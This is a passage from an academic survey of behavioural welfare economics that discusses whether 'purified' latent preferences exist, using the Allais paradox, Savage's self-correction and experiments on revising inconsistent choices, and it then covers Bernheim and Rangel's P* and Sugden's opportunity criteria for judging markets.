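The third objection is that policy should help people get what they choose rather than try to satisfy their purified preferences. Hausman replies that one can value people's opportunities and still think they will sometimes choose badly. Infante and colleagues say their main argument doesn't depend on this dispute. They claim that we have no general reason to expect context-independent latent preferences to exist. If Joe has no such preference between cake and fruit, a government can't satisfy one, whether or not it would be entitled to try.

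### Consistency without an inner agent

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, thinks the two sides were stuck because Hausman had denied the need for an inner agent without saying what a purified preference is instead. To fill this gap, Beck separates two ideas of rationality. A person is procedurally rational if she forms her attitudes by reasoning correctly, and structurally rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them.

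Beck illustrates the difference with a billionaire who pays people to hold inconsistent beliefs. Suppose he offers someone a fortune to believe that it is raining, that the street is wet if it is raining, and that the street is dry. If the money would save humanity, someone reasoning well might conclude that they should accept, but the three beliefs would still be inconsistent.

The philosopher John Broome has tried to state the rules of structural rationality precisely. One rule covers Joe's case. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that choosing fruit over cake is necessary for this, and believes that the choice is up to him, then he is structurally irrational unless he also intends to choose the fruit. If he intends to take the cake instead, he has to change at least one of these intentions or beliefs to be structurally rational.

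Beck defines Joe's purified preferences as those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes satisfy all such rules but are otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. Replacing Joe's intention to take cake with an intention to take fruit removes the clash with one change, so his purified preference is for fruit. The economist has said nothing about how Joe thinks, and Joe might need a friend to point out the clash.

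This is a good reply to the premise that the person must have a way of reasoning that would produce her latent preferences. The economist compares Joe with an idealised version of him, which makes sense even if nothing in Joe's head resembles that version. Beck accepts that the reply also creates two problems that would not arise if there were a real inner agent.

One objection is that the imaginary Joe, whose attitudes fit together better, doesn't exist, and it isn't obvious why his preferences should matter to the real Joe. Beck relies on Hausman's view that preferences are only evidence of welfare. Beck thinks that if the imaginary Joe's preferences are good evidence of what would benefit him, and the two Joes differ only in how well their attitudes fit together, those preferences are also good evidence of what would benefit the real Joe. A critic might say that the real Joe, given an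 apple, would swap it for a chocolate bar. Beck replies that this affects what we should do for Joe, but not whether eating the apple would be good for him.

The other problem is that Joe could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. That too takes only one change, so the version of Joe who wants cake is, at first sight, as close to the real one as the version who wants fruit. Beck points out that dropping the concern for health may cause conflicts elsewhere in Joe's life, but accepts that there will often be ties. He would break them with commonplaces about welfare, such as that health is generally good for people. He gives these less weight than a consistent person's preferences, so if Joe's attitudes were already consistent and he wanted cake, that preference would take priority.

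The tie-breaker gives a sensible answer about fruit, but it relies on a general belief about health rather than Joe's own judgement. It also does not help with the mug. The student could become consistent by raising her price as a chooser or by lowering her price as a seller. Each takes one change, and there is no general belief about the value of mugs to decide between them.

### Several ways to be consistent

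Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that ties of this kind defeat purification in principle whenever people's attitudes are vague or unsettled. She accepts that purified preferences needn't exist inside anyone and can be the preferences a person ought to have. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone ought to follow expected utility theory, but she denies it follows that an economist can measure people's welfare as if they already did. They ought to settle on some consistent ranking, but the theory and their present attitudes might not determine which one.

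One of Thoma's examples is a renter comparing three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | small | medium | close |
| **D** | medium | short | far |
| **E** | large | long | medium |

The renter cares about space, travel and nature, and she prefers whichever flat of a pair is better on more of these counts. She therefore prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E, which is a cycle. Reversing any one of the three preferences would remove it. Reversing the first puts C at the top of her ranking, reversing the second puts D there, and reversing the third puts E there, so an economist who looks for the smallest correction has three candidates. The renter has never decided how much of one attribute is worth how much of another.

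A single vague desire can cause the same problem. Suppose a landlord replaces the fittings in a tacky flat one at a time until it is tasteful. The renter may see no difference at any single step, and so be indifferent each time, but she clearly prefers the last version to the first. Thoma adds that people's attitudes to risk may be equally unsettled, so someone who gives the usual answers to the Allais problem could become consistent by becoming either more or less cautious.

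A planner could break these ties by appealing to what is objectively good for the renter. Thoma replies that the planner would then be measuring something else, and would have given up at least part of the promise to defer to people's own attitudes. The same reply applies to Beck's commonplaces about health.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, is more optimistic. He defends the view that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers, provided she has accurate information and her preferences are consistent enough. He agrees with Beck that these conditions don't specify how anyone forms a preference, so they don't require an inner agent. He also argues that consistent preferences tend to serve people better. For example, if the renter prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E, she might pay a small fee for each swap and end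 up back at C with less money.

This gives her a good reason to settle on a ranking, but any of the three rankings would protect her equally well. Not every context-dependent pattern exposes people to such losses. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never exchanges what she already has can't lose money in a circle of trades, although no context-independent ranking explains her behaviour. A seller who keeps her mug is a milder case. When people's valuations vary with the context, Fumagalli would let the economist report upper and lower bounds on what they would pay. For the mug, these bounds are the ends of the range that P* leaves unranked. Reporting bounds is defensible, but a planner who accepts them is no longer looking for the student's one true valuation.

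### Which corrections survive

In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2024) argues that the critique doesn't justify abandoning true preferences altogether, and that economists should instead find out the source of each context-dependent choice, because the source determines whether they may correct it. Classifying choices by their source is also a good way to sort the methods.

The planner needs only a receipt or a bill to correct the shopper who forgets the sales tax or the electricity customer who switches to a more expensive tariff. He doesn't have to assume that either of them could rank everything they might ever buy. The objection that correcting preferences assumes an inner rational agent also barely applies to Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler, Fiona. The economist does assume that her attitude to money stays the same when he corrects her beliefs about the coin, but he could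 check this by showing her the coin's record and offering the gambles again.

The charge does apply to the jacket buyer, because shifts in her attention are enough to explain both purchases. As Infante and colleagues say of such cases, calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. The economist arrives at $10 per winter by assuming that she has a fixed set of underlying weights.

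It also applies to the doctor who corrects his unconscious patient's answers for probability weighting, if he claims to be finding her true utilities. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is supposed to be. In the first Allais choice, taking the gamble lowers the chance of winning at least $500,000 from 100 to 99 per cent, and in the second it lowers it from 11 to 10 per cent. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weights, the first drop lowers the decision weight by about 0.088 and the second by about 0.009, so the same percentage point counts about ten times as much next to certainty. That fits what people choose. But the question states the probabilities, and anyone who has just read "1 per cent" can say what the chance is. Unlike Fiona, who has a false belief, a person who makes these choices only acts as if she had one.

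The doctor still has to treat his patient. Infante and colleagues would let him use the same formula as regularisation, which means adjusting her inconsistent answers to fit the model he wants to use, without claiming that the result was in her mind. Bleichrodt and colleagues come close to this view when they concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial and defend their method as the best available for urgent decisions. The doctor could defend the treatment as a reasonable decision on poor evidence, but not as what she really wanted.

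## Would a flawless reasoner choose consistently?

A doctor who claims to have found his patient's true utilities assumes that they would be consistent if she reasoned without error. Thaler and Sunstein assume the same about cafeteria customers. They say that ordinary people lack Einstein's intelligence, the memory of IBM's Big Blue and Gandhi's willpower, and encourage readers to infer that this is why people choose inconsistently. Infante and colleagues test the inference by imagining someone who has all three.

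SuperReasoner is a hypothetical flawless reasoner who knows everything in every publication and database and never overlooks a dish. Otherwise he is like Joe, who wavers between cake and fruit, and he feels whatever Joe feels at the counter. Joe takes whichever of the two is more prominent, and would even pay slightly more for it. The cafeteria director can treat SuperReasoner's choice as Joe's latent preference only if the display doesn't sway SuperReasoner too.

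### Is the cake at the front the same cake?

The economist Michael Bacharach argued that whether choices are consistent depends on how we describe the options. Joe may see himself as choosing between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back". After the director rearranges the counter, he chooses between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back". He takes the cake the first time and the apple the second, but under these descriptions he has never faced the same pair twice. He looks inconsistent only to an economist who assumes that a cake is the same option wherever it stands. The axioms of decision theory apply only after someone has listed the options, so SuperReasoner could understand them perfectly and still not know which list is correct.

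Bacharach is right about decision theory, but his argument doesn't tell us much about Joe. As Bernheim and Rangel pointed out, we could make any conflicting choices consistent by describing the options in enough detail. Once Joe has carried his tray to a table, he has the same meal whichever part of the counter it came from. If he agrees that the cake's position made the meal no better or worse, he has a good reason to treat the two cakes as one option. Infante and colleagues accept that Bacharach's argument has less force against Hausman, who thinks good reasoning includes recognising that some factors ought to be irrelevant. So they grant that position is irrelevant and give a second argument.

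### When reasons run out

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he has to decide how much health is worth how much enjoyment. If some formula gave the right answer, he could calculate it. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument, in behavioural economics or the theory of rational choice, that such a formula must exist.

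Suppose SuperReasoner can't judge either dish to be better. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He has enough self-control to resist if he concludes that the other dish is better, but he hasn't concluded that. Infante and colleagues think he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking the dish at the front.

He can choose by position and still agree that it is irrelevant, because he doesn't have to treat it as a reason. A shopper who wants one of twenty identical tins usually takes the nearest, and we don't accuse her of overvaluing nearness, because she has to take one of them.

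The dishes differ from the tins in that SuperReasoner doesn't judge the dishes equally good. If he did, the director could get him to take the fruit, wherever it stood, by offering five cents with it. When he can't rank the dishes, five cents may not be enough, because fruit with five cents may be just as hard to compare with cake as fruit alone. He might therefore pay a small premium for the more prominent dish, as Joe does.

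This shows that a flawless reasoner could make context-dependent choices, but Infante and colleagues only suppose that Joe's reasons fail to settle his choice. Another man might behave exactly like Joe at the counter but care far more about his health than about a few minutes of pleasure. With perfect reasoning and self-control, he would take the fruit every time. The director can't tell the two men apart by watching them choose.

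### Does he have to rank them anyway?

Even Hausman doesn't claim that logic requires a person to be able to rank every pair of options, although some people think rationality does. SuperReasoner can choose lunch without a complete ranking.

Even if rationality did require a complete ranking, this wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking wherever his reasons gave him none. He might rank those dishes alphabetically, which puts cake above fruit. A second SuperReasoner, also based on Joe, might use reverse alphabetical order. Both would be consistent and have all of Joe's feelings and all of the facts, so the director would have no reason to choose one over the other as a guide to what Joe wants. Infante and colleagues conclude that such an invented preference is latent in Joe only in "the most tenuous sense".

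Another reply is that other people could exploit someone with an incomplete ranking, much as they could exploit the renter whose preferences form a cycle. The director could move the cake to the front and charge SuperReasoner ten cents to swap his fruit for it, then move the fruit to the front and charge him another ten cents to swap back.

SuperReasoner can avoid this without ranking cake against fruit. He remembers the first swap and knows that fruit with more money is better than the same fruit with less, so he can refuse any exchange that would return him to a dish he held earlier but with less money. This rule stops the director after one swap and still leaves SuperReasoner free to take whichever dish is at the front tomorrow.

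### Savage corrects himself

The Allais paradox shows that even someone unusually well qualified to reason about risk can choose inconsistently. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, developed a set of axioms for expected utility theory. When he first saw the two choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, he gave the usual inconsistent answers. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets wins.

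| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

People usually choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. To see why expected utility theory rules out this combination, let the utility of $0 be 0, the utility of $500,000 be 1 and the utility of $2,500,000 be v.

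1. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v is less than 1.1.
2. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10v > 0.11, so v is more than 1.1.

These choices break the independence axiom. Under the axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another must keep that preference if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. In the table, tickets 1 to 11 offer a choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, $500,000 in the first pair and nothing in the second, so according to the axiom they shouldn't affect the choice.

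Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to Gambles 1 and 4. But he had proposed his axioms as a standard for good decisions, so he thought he had to give up one of the two preferences. He ignored tickets 12 to 100 and decided that he would rather keep a gift of $500,000 than exchange it for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2,500,000. He therefore kept his preference for Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had corrected an error.

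Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage changing his mind, but they deny that he uncovered a preference he had held all along. His question about the gift posed a third choice, and his answer agreed with one of his earlier choices and conflicted with the other. He trusted this answer because he felt surer of it. If he had started with the second pair, he might have thought that a prize five times as large was worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning. He could then have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which would also have satisfied his axioms.

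Savage's question may also have biased his answer. The gift and the prize in Gamble 1 are both certain, but neither gamble in the second pair offers a certain prize. If people prefer Gamble 1 because certainty attracts them, many will want to keep the gift for the same reason. Someone who thinks this attraction is the error would say that Savage should have revised his preference for Gamble 1 instead.

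### Whether probability weighting is an error

The doctor's correction for probability weighting treats the usual Allais answers as a mistake. Infante and colleagues argue that these answers would be an error of reasoning only if people set out to calculate the expected utility of each gamble and then used the wrong probabilities. They find it implausible that people who give these answers do anything like this.

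Expected utility theory still predicts many choices fairly well, and Infante and colleagues explain this more simply than by supposing that people attempt the calculation. However people choose between gambles, they will tend to prefer larger prizes and larger chances of winning, and the theory combines these two tendencies in a formula. It can therefore approximate what people choose without describing how they reason. Even if prospect theory predicts the Allais choices better, that is not evidence that the people who make them have reasoned badly.

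Infante and colleagues suggest that economists see errors here because of how they build models. They often start with the standard formula and add a psychological effect, such as a curve that turns probabilities into decision weights. This is a good way to make predictions, because they can reuse existing results and measure how much the addition helps. But starting with the standard formula doesn't show that people who follow it reason better, even though it makes it tempting to treat the added effect as a mistake.

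A defender of the correction could reply that a person can make a mistake without having a false belief. A patient might agree, after thinking about it, that a percentage point should count the same wherever it falls. Her earlier answers would then be wrong by her own standard. The reply is reasonable, but the doctor needs evidence that she would agree.

### Tidying the data instead

Without such evidence, the doctor can still use the formula as regularisation, without claiming anything about what was in his patient's mind. Infante and colleagues compare this with a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home, although some real job seekers have two and others have none. A researcher using the model has to assign each of them one home, but she wouldn't claim to have discovered where a homeless person really lives.

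Whether the doctor can claim to know what his patient really wanted matters most when the decision is close. In the earlier example, only the corrected reading of her answer favoured a treatment with a 45 per cent chance of success. He should go ahead if the correction recovers her true utility, but otherwise he needs another reason to prefer the corrected reading. With a 60 per cent chance of success, both readings favour treatment, so he loses little by not claiming to know what she really wanted.

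### Do people want to be consistent?

Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would accept Savage's axiom. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of the Allais problem, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern was still to violate the axiom.

The sample was small and no money was at stake, but researchers later repeated the experiment with 147 people choosing for real money and got a similar result. Sixty people broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, but many people switched in each direction. The 60 who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying it. The 87 who had obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position, and 31 of them switched to the usual Allais choices.

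In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise choices that broke their own rules. They presented each rule as a diagram, and participants could either let the rule make a later choice for them or choose for themselves. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that reverses a preference whenever independence would preserve it. The 110 laboratory participants accepted the six genuine rules about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites about 10 per cent.

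Many participants then broke rules they had accepted, and 75 per cent of those who accepted independence violated it at least once. Participants who saw such a conflict could change their gambles, drop the rule, do both or change nothing. Across all six rules, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. The results were less favourable for independence, especially in a second experiment with 500 people online.

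| Rule accepted and then broken | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence, laboratory** | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| **Its opposite, laboratory** | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| **Independence, online** | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| **Its opposite, online** | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that left a conflict.) Online, people who had accepted the absurd rule were just as likely to change their gambles to fit it as people who had accepted independence were to change theirs to fit independence. So someone who revises a choice to satisfy independence may simply be following a rule she has already accepted. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, allowing for each person having made many choices, and found that people favoured only two of the six genuine rules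 over their opposites.

One rule was transitivity, and the other was that someone who takes an option from a set of three should also take it from any pair in that set that includes it. Bayle and colleagues tested the second rule in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. They again found that people were more willing to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite, though the effect was smaller. They suggest that people may not notice when they have broken more complicated rules such as independence. If so, the weak results for independence don't show that people reject it.

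In the online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether participants check a tempting first answer. When their choices conflicted with independence, participants with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the axiom 36 per cent of the time and dropped the axiom 17 per cent of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. This is only a correlation, and even the best scorers were far from SuperReasoners. Still, we would expect the opposite pattern if people moved towards expected utility theory as their reasoning improved.

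The strongest evidence that people want to be consistent comes from simpler questions. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. They replaced independence with six principles that are easier to understand. One is that a student should make the same choice whether a gamble appears as two successive draws or as a single draw with the same overall chances. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

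Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later for a second round. Over the two rounds, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of those possible to 8.4 per cent, and their cyclic choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students changed these only 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for inconsistent pairs, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. But a student who sees two conflicting answers side by side may guess that the researchers want them to match.

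Reconsidering their choices did not reduce the students' violations of one principle, which concerns comparisons with what might have happened instead. Someone who turns down a certain $500,000 and then wins nothing may make this comparison, so the students may have resisted the part of expected utility theory that matters most in the Allais paradox.

### Discovering a preference or forming one

Benjamin and colleagues assume that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation and without cognitive error. They admit that removing some errors might not bring the person closer to those preferences, though they found no sign that further rounds of reconsideration within a session undid the effects of earlier ones. But if SuperReasoner could settle on either ranking of cake and fruit, there is no single preference that an ordinary person gets closer to by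 deliberating more.

A revised choice can last whether the person discovered it or invented it. Someone who invents an alphabetical ranking of desserts and remembers it will give the same answer a month later. A better test of discovery is whether people end up with the same preference when they start from different questions or hear different arguments. The experiment with 147 people gives some reason to doubt that they do, since substantial numbers moved towards whichever position they had just read a case for. But the researchers chose each person's argument based on her first answers, so the experiment doesn't show what she would have done after reading the other argument.

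*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the two main experimental approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". A participant who learns a principle this way may recognise something she has always cared about, or she may adopt the principle because she finds it persuasive. A researcher who sees only that her choices become consistent can't tell which has happened.

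Either way, a planner has good reason to respect a person's new preference once she has it. If Savage says, after careful thought, that he wants Gamble 3, someone choosing for him should give it to him. But the planner can't assume that a person who hasn't thought it through already has that preference. The unconscious patient, who can't be asked now, might have settled on a different answer if she had begun with another question.

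## Welfare and opportunity without latent preferences

If the unconscious patient and the student with the mug have no latent preferences to recover, economists can still rank options where a person's choices are consistent, as Bernheim and Rangel do. Or they can assess what people are able to get instead of ranking what they end up with. Robert Sugden takes the second approach, partly because he thinks Bernheim and Rangel still rely on a kind of latent preference.

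### Is pruning a kind of purification?

Bernheim and Rangel's planner discards suspect choices, then uses P* to find the comparisons on which the remaining choices agree. Infante and colleagues say this is similar to purification, because the planner corrects some choices and then respects only those that don't vary with context.

Sugden has since narrowed the charge in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which replies to critics of his 2018 book. He agrees that P* itself involves no inner rational agent, since it only rules out welfare judgements that none of the person's choices support. But he still objects to the pruning. Suppose Joe chooses x over y when he understands the options and y over x when he doesn't, and the planner concludes that x is better for him. According to Sugden, the planner is relying on reasoning that Joe never carried out, and on the preference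 Joe would have revealed if he had.

That description is fair, but some corrections are less doubtful than others. Norma, for example, chooses the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. The planner can open both boxes and let her choose again. He doesn't need to know how a flawless reasoner would weigh cake against fruit, the requirement that made purification hard to defend. Sugden himself accepts that some such corrections may be unobjectionable.

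Sugden is less willing to accept the work on compound interest. In the earlier example, Ambuehl and colleagues would accept the student's valuation of "$20 in 12 days" and treat her lower valuation of the same investment, described by its daily rate of return, as a mistake. Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages for describing one investment, neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that someone untrained in finance values an investment by working out what it will pay and then discounting that sum. If she doesn't, she may have no separate belief about the payment for an economist to correct.

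The two descriptions are less symmetrical than two languages, because the student can spend $20 but can't spend a rate of 6 per cent a day. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, suggests a test. Someone who knows only the rate may be willing to pay to learn the final sum, while someone who knows the final sum may pay nothing to learn the rate. This behaviour would show that the final sum gives people the information they need. The test wouldn't help with the mug, because sellers and choosers already have the same information.

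### Why a planner should defer to choices

Even if pruning is acceptable, it isn't obvious why only choices that don't vary with context should count. If Joe's choice between cake and fruit changes with the display, perhaps our ranking of what is good for him should change too. Bernheim and Rangel could answer that only his steady choices express what he truly prefers. But they would then be assuming a latent preference after all, even if it doesn't cover every pair of options.

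Thoma, another contributor to the debate about Sugden's book, defends P* without this assumption. On her account, the planner should defer to the things a person cares about, such as health, taste and cost, rather than to an overall ranking of meals. People usually form such a ranking only when they have to choose, and what they care about may be too vague to determine one. So unless there is good evidence of a misunderstanding, the planner should treat each choice as one acceptable way of weighing the person's concerns.

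Suppose Joe takes the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday because the director has rearranged the counter. Both choices may be acceptable, in which case neither dish serves his concerns better overall. If he never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, he rejects it under every weighing of his concerns that he actually uses. P* therefore ranks the other dishes above liquorice but leaves cake and fruit unranked. Thoma doesn't have to claim that this ranking exists in Joe's mind, or that he would choose consistently if he reasoned perfectly.

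The same account explains why the planner may correct Norma's choice of box. She was wrong only about how to get the fruit she wanted. Bernheim had drawn much the same distinction between judgements about means and judgements about ends.

Sugden replies that a person's concerns may be just as unstable as her choices. Joe may care most about his health when he looks in the mirror, and about small pleasures when he looks at cake. Sugden cites Daniel Kahneman's observation that whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. If Joe's concerns shift in this way, an ideal reasoner has no fixed set of concerns to start from.

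This reply weakens pruning more than it weakens P*. If Joe never takes liquorice, he rejects it whatever his concerns are at the time, and the planner doesn't need to know them. But to correct Joe's reasoning, the planner has to hold those concerns fixed. This is easy with a box of fruit, since Joe can look inside and choose again a moment later. It is much harder if Joe has to take a course in finance first, because the course may change what he cares about as well as what he understands.

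P* can also make a person's concerns look more settled than they are. Suppose Thoma's renter can't decide between her three flats and takes whichever one the agent shows her first. If the planner knows only how she chooses when the agent shows the flats in one order, he will see no conflict and rank the first flat at the top. To find out that she has no settled view, he would have to learn what she does when the order changes.

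Thoma accepts that her defence still allows the planner to overrule people about the means to their goals. This is a problem for anyone who defers to choices out of respect for the chooser rather than because choices are good evidence of her interests. If a government should respect a citizen's goals even when they are bad for her, it needs a reason to overrule her when she pursues them badly.

### Four axioms that can't all hold

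In *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) trace the disagreement to four axioms, which they also set out formally in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (2023). They define a context as a combination of features that influence a person's choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to her welfare. They write x C_γ y if she chooses x over y in context γ, and x ≻_γ y if x is better for her than y in that context. For convenience, they assume that both relations compare every pair of options.

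- **Normative individualism:** x is better than y in a given context only if she would choose x over y in at least one context. If she would choose x over y in every context, then x is better.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** C_γ is the same in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** ≻_γ is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in every context, ≻_γ is the same as C_γ.

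Behavioural context-independence is a claim about how people choose, while the other three concern what is good for them. If it is true, the remaining two follow from normative individualism. Someone who chooses x over y once will choose it in every context, so x is always better for her. Her welfare ranking therefore matches her choices and never changes.

Now suppose the student keeps the mug as a seller but takes $5 over the mug as a chooser. Since she chooses each option in one of the two roles, normative individualism doesn't rule out any of the following rankings.

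| Better for her as a seller | Better for her as a chooser | Normative context-independence | Consumer sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Mug | holds | fails |
| $5 | $5 | holds | fails |
| Mug | $5 | fails | holds |
| $5 | Mug | fails | fails |

No row satisfies both of the last two axioms. If her choices vary, a ranking that always matches them must vary too.

This contradiction doesn't by itself show that purification is impossible, although Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call their paper an impossibility result. They conclude only that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from inconsistent choices. The top two rows show why. An economist who insists on a single ranking gives up consumer sovereignty and still has to choose between the mug and the money without help from the axioms.

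Thaler, Sunstein and others who try to recover latent preferences keep normative context-independence but give up consumer sovereignty. They also intend to keep normative individualism, but may lose it if they decide that a man would be better off with a salad he wouldn't order in any context.

Bernheim and Rangel drop the assumption that every pair can be compared, so they don't have to pick a row. P* is the same in every context and leaves the mug and the $5 unranked. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev see this as a way of preserving behavioural context-independence by using only the choices that satisfy it.

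The economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross also give up consumer sovereignty. They use simple gambles in the laboratory to estimate the attitude to risk that best fits a person's choices, and use it to judge whether she buys the right insurance. They treat preferences as descriptions that help us make sense of behaviour, not as states inside the person. This brings them close to regularisation, though they still need a reason to trust laboratory choices over those made in an insurance office.

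Kahneman and his co-authors proposed measuring welfare by pleasure and pain as people experience them. This standard satisfies neither normative context-independence nor consumer sovereignty. Ice cream may give someone more pleasure than a doughnut in summer and less in winter, and she may not choose the one she would enjoy more.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev classify Sugden as keeping consumer sovereignty, which would put him in the third row of the table. This doesn't quite fit his view, because he declines to rank the mug and the money at all, even to say that the mug is better for the student as a seller and the money better for her as a chooser.

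### Letting people compare their own contexts

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, propose that the person herself should confront the judgements she makes in different contexts. Their criterion of self-determination ranks one situation above another if people in the first are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face the same choice.

An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows what this might involve. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this description, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so the certain option meant 400 people would die. In this group, 22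 per cent chose it. Under the criterion, a health official who has read both descriptions is in a better position than one who has read only the first, whichever programme she chooses.

In later work, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, which they call consumer autonomy. Under this principle, the economist should not automatically follow a person's choice if that person is unaware of some irrelevant influence on it. In their example, a politician called Smith sets up a team of supporters to artificially boost his visibility on social media. A voter favours Smith partly because of this visibility, without realising it. If the voter learns of this influence and still supports Smith, the economist has less reason to doubt the voter's choice. But awareness isn't always enough, because someone may know exactly what is tempting her and still wish she could resist.

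This is a sensible way to treat Joe, since the cafeteria director could tell him how the display affects people. But someone still has to decide which influences are irrelevant. The voter may regard such tactics as a normal part of politics, or even as a sign of competence. If Joe still wants cake at the counter and fruit at the mirror after hearing about both, the director can't use the criterion to decide which to serve.

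### What a market lets people get

Sugden avoids the question of which dish is better for Joe. Under his individual opportunity criterion, having more options is in a person's interest, whether or not her choices are consistent. If one set contains everything in another plus something else, the larger set gives her more opportunity.

Suppose Joe brings four apples to a market and Sue brings four chocolate bars, and the price of a bar is one apple. Joe can go home with any of five combinations, from four apples to four bars. After lunch he would swap one apple for a bar, but late in the afternoon he would swap three. P* therefore doesn't rank one bar and three apples against three bars and one apple. If a new rule limits everyone to a single swap, Joe has only two combinations left, both of which he could already get. We can tell that the rule reduces his opportunity without knowing what mood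 he will be in.

Sugden assesses the market as a whole using the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion. It requires that, for any group of people and any exchange they could carry out with the goods they own, either everyone in the group can choose their part of the exchange at market prices, or at least one of them has another option that is unambiguously better than their part. For Joe and Sue, there are three kinds of exchange to check.

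1. If Joe gives two apples for two bars, both of them can choose this at the market price.
2. If Joe gives three apples for two bars, he has a better option, because he could get the same two bars and keep an extra apple.
3. If Joe gives two apples for three bars, Sue has a better option, because she could get the same two apples and keep an extra bar.

The same reasoning covers every other exchange they could make, so the criterion holds. It fails if they are limited to one swap, because Joe and Sue have enough to exchange two apples for two bars, but the rule stops them from doing so, and neither has an option that provides at least as much of both goods as that exchange would. The criterion fails even if they wouldn't want to swap two today.

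Sugden shows that the criterion holds in every competitive equilibrium, where prices make the amounts people want to buy equal the amounts they want to sell. If Joe comes to the market late in the afternoon, the price may have to change, but the argument also holds at the new price.

Bernheim and Rangel's standard of market efficiency becomes easier to meet as people's choices conflict more. Bernheim suspects that Sugden's criterion has a similar weakness. Sugden correctly replies that it can't, because it uses people's choices only to check that the market clears. But his individual criterion can't compare a shop that sells apples and chocolate with one that sells apples and nuts.

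Bernheim also objects that an economy either satisfies the interactive criterion or doesn't, so a planner can't use it to rank imperfect economies. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension in which interactive opportunity grows when more of the exchanges people could carry out pass the test.

Suppose a bar trades for three apples in one village and one apple in another, and a barrier prevents trade between them. The barrier stops a man with apples in the first village and a woman with bars in the second from exchanging two apples for one bar, and neither has an unambiguously better option at home. If the barrier comes down and the price settles at two apples in both villages, they can make the exchange, so interactive opportunity has increased. But a man with apples in the second village used to get a bar for one apple and now needs two, so his own opportunities have shrunk.

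### Advice to citizens

Sugden has to explain why people should care about opportunity without saying that it makes them better off. His answer is based on whom he advises. Most welfare economists advise a planner who decides what is good for other people. Sugden is a contractarian, which here means that he advises citizens about arrangements they could each accept for their own benefit.

Sugden compares his advice with that of a financial adviser. A woman of 30 who is choosing a pension doesn't know whether she will want to spend it on a cruise, on dementia care or on a home for stray dogs. Her adviser can still tell her that, other things being equal, a larger pension is in her interest, without knowing what will matter to her at 80 or whether she will be consistent about it. In the same way, Sugden tells citizens that markets that offer them more options are in their interest.

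Sugden accepts that markets can't be fair in the sense of protecting everyone from losses like that of the man who now pays two apples for a bar of chocolate. His reason is that everyone can have a wide range of opportunities only if each person's range depends on how others use theirs. The man may still expect to gain more from open markets over his lifetime than he has lost on chocolate. Many people could plausibly expect this, but it doesn't follow from the theorem about competitive equilibrium.

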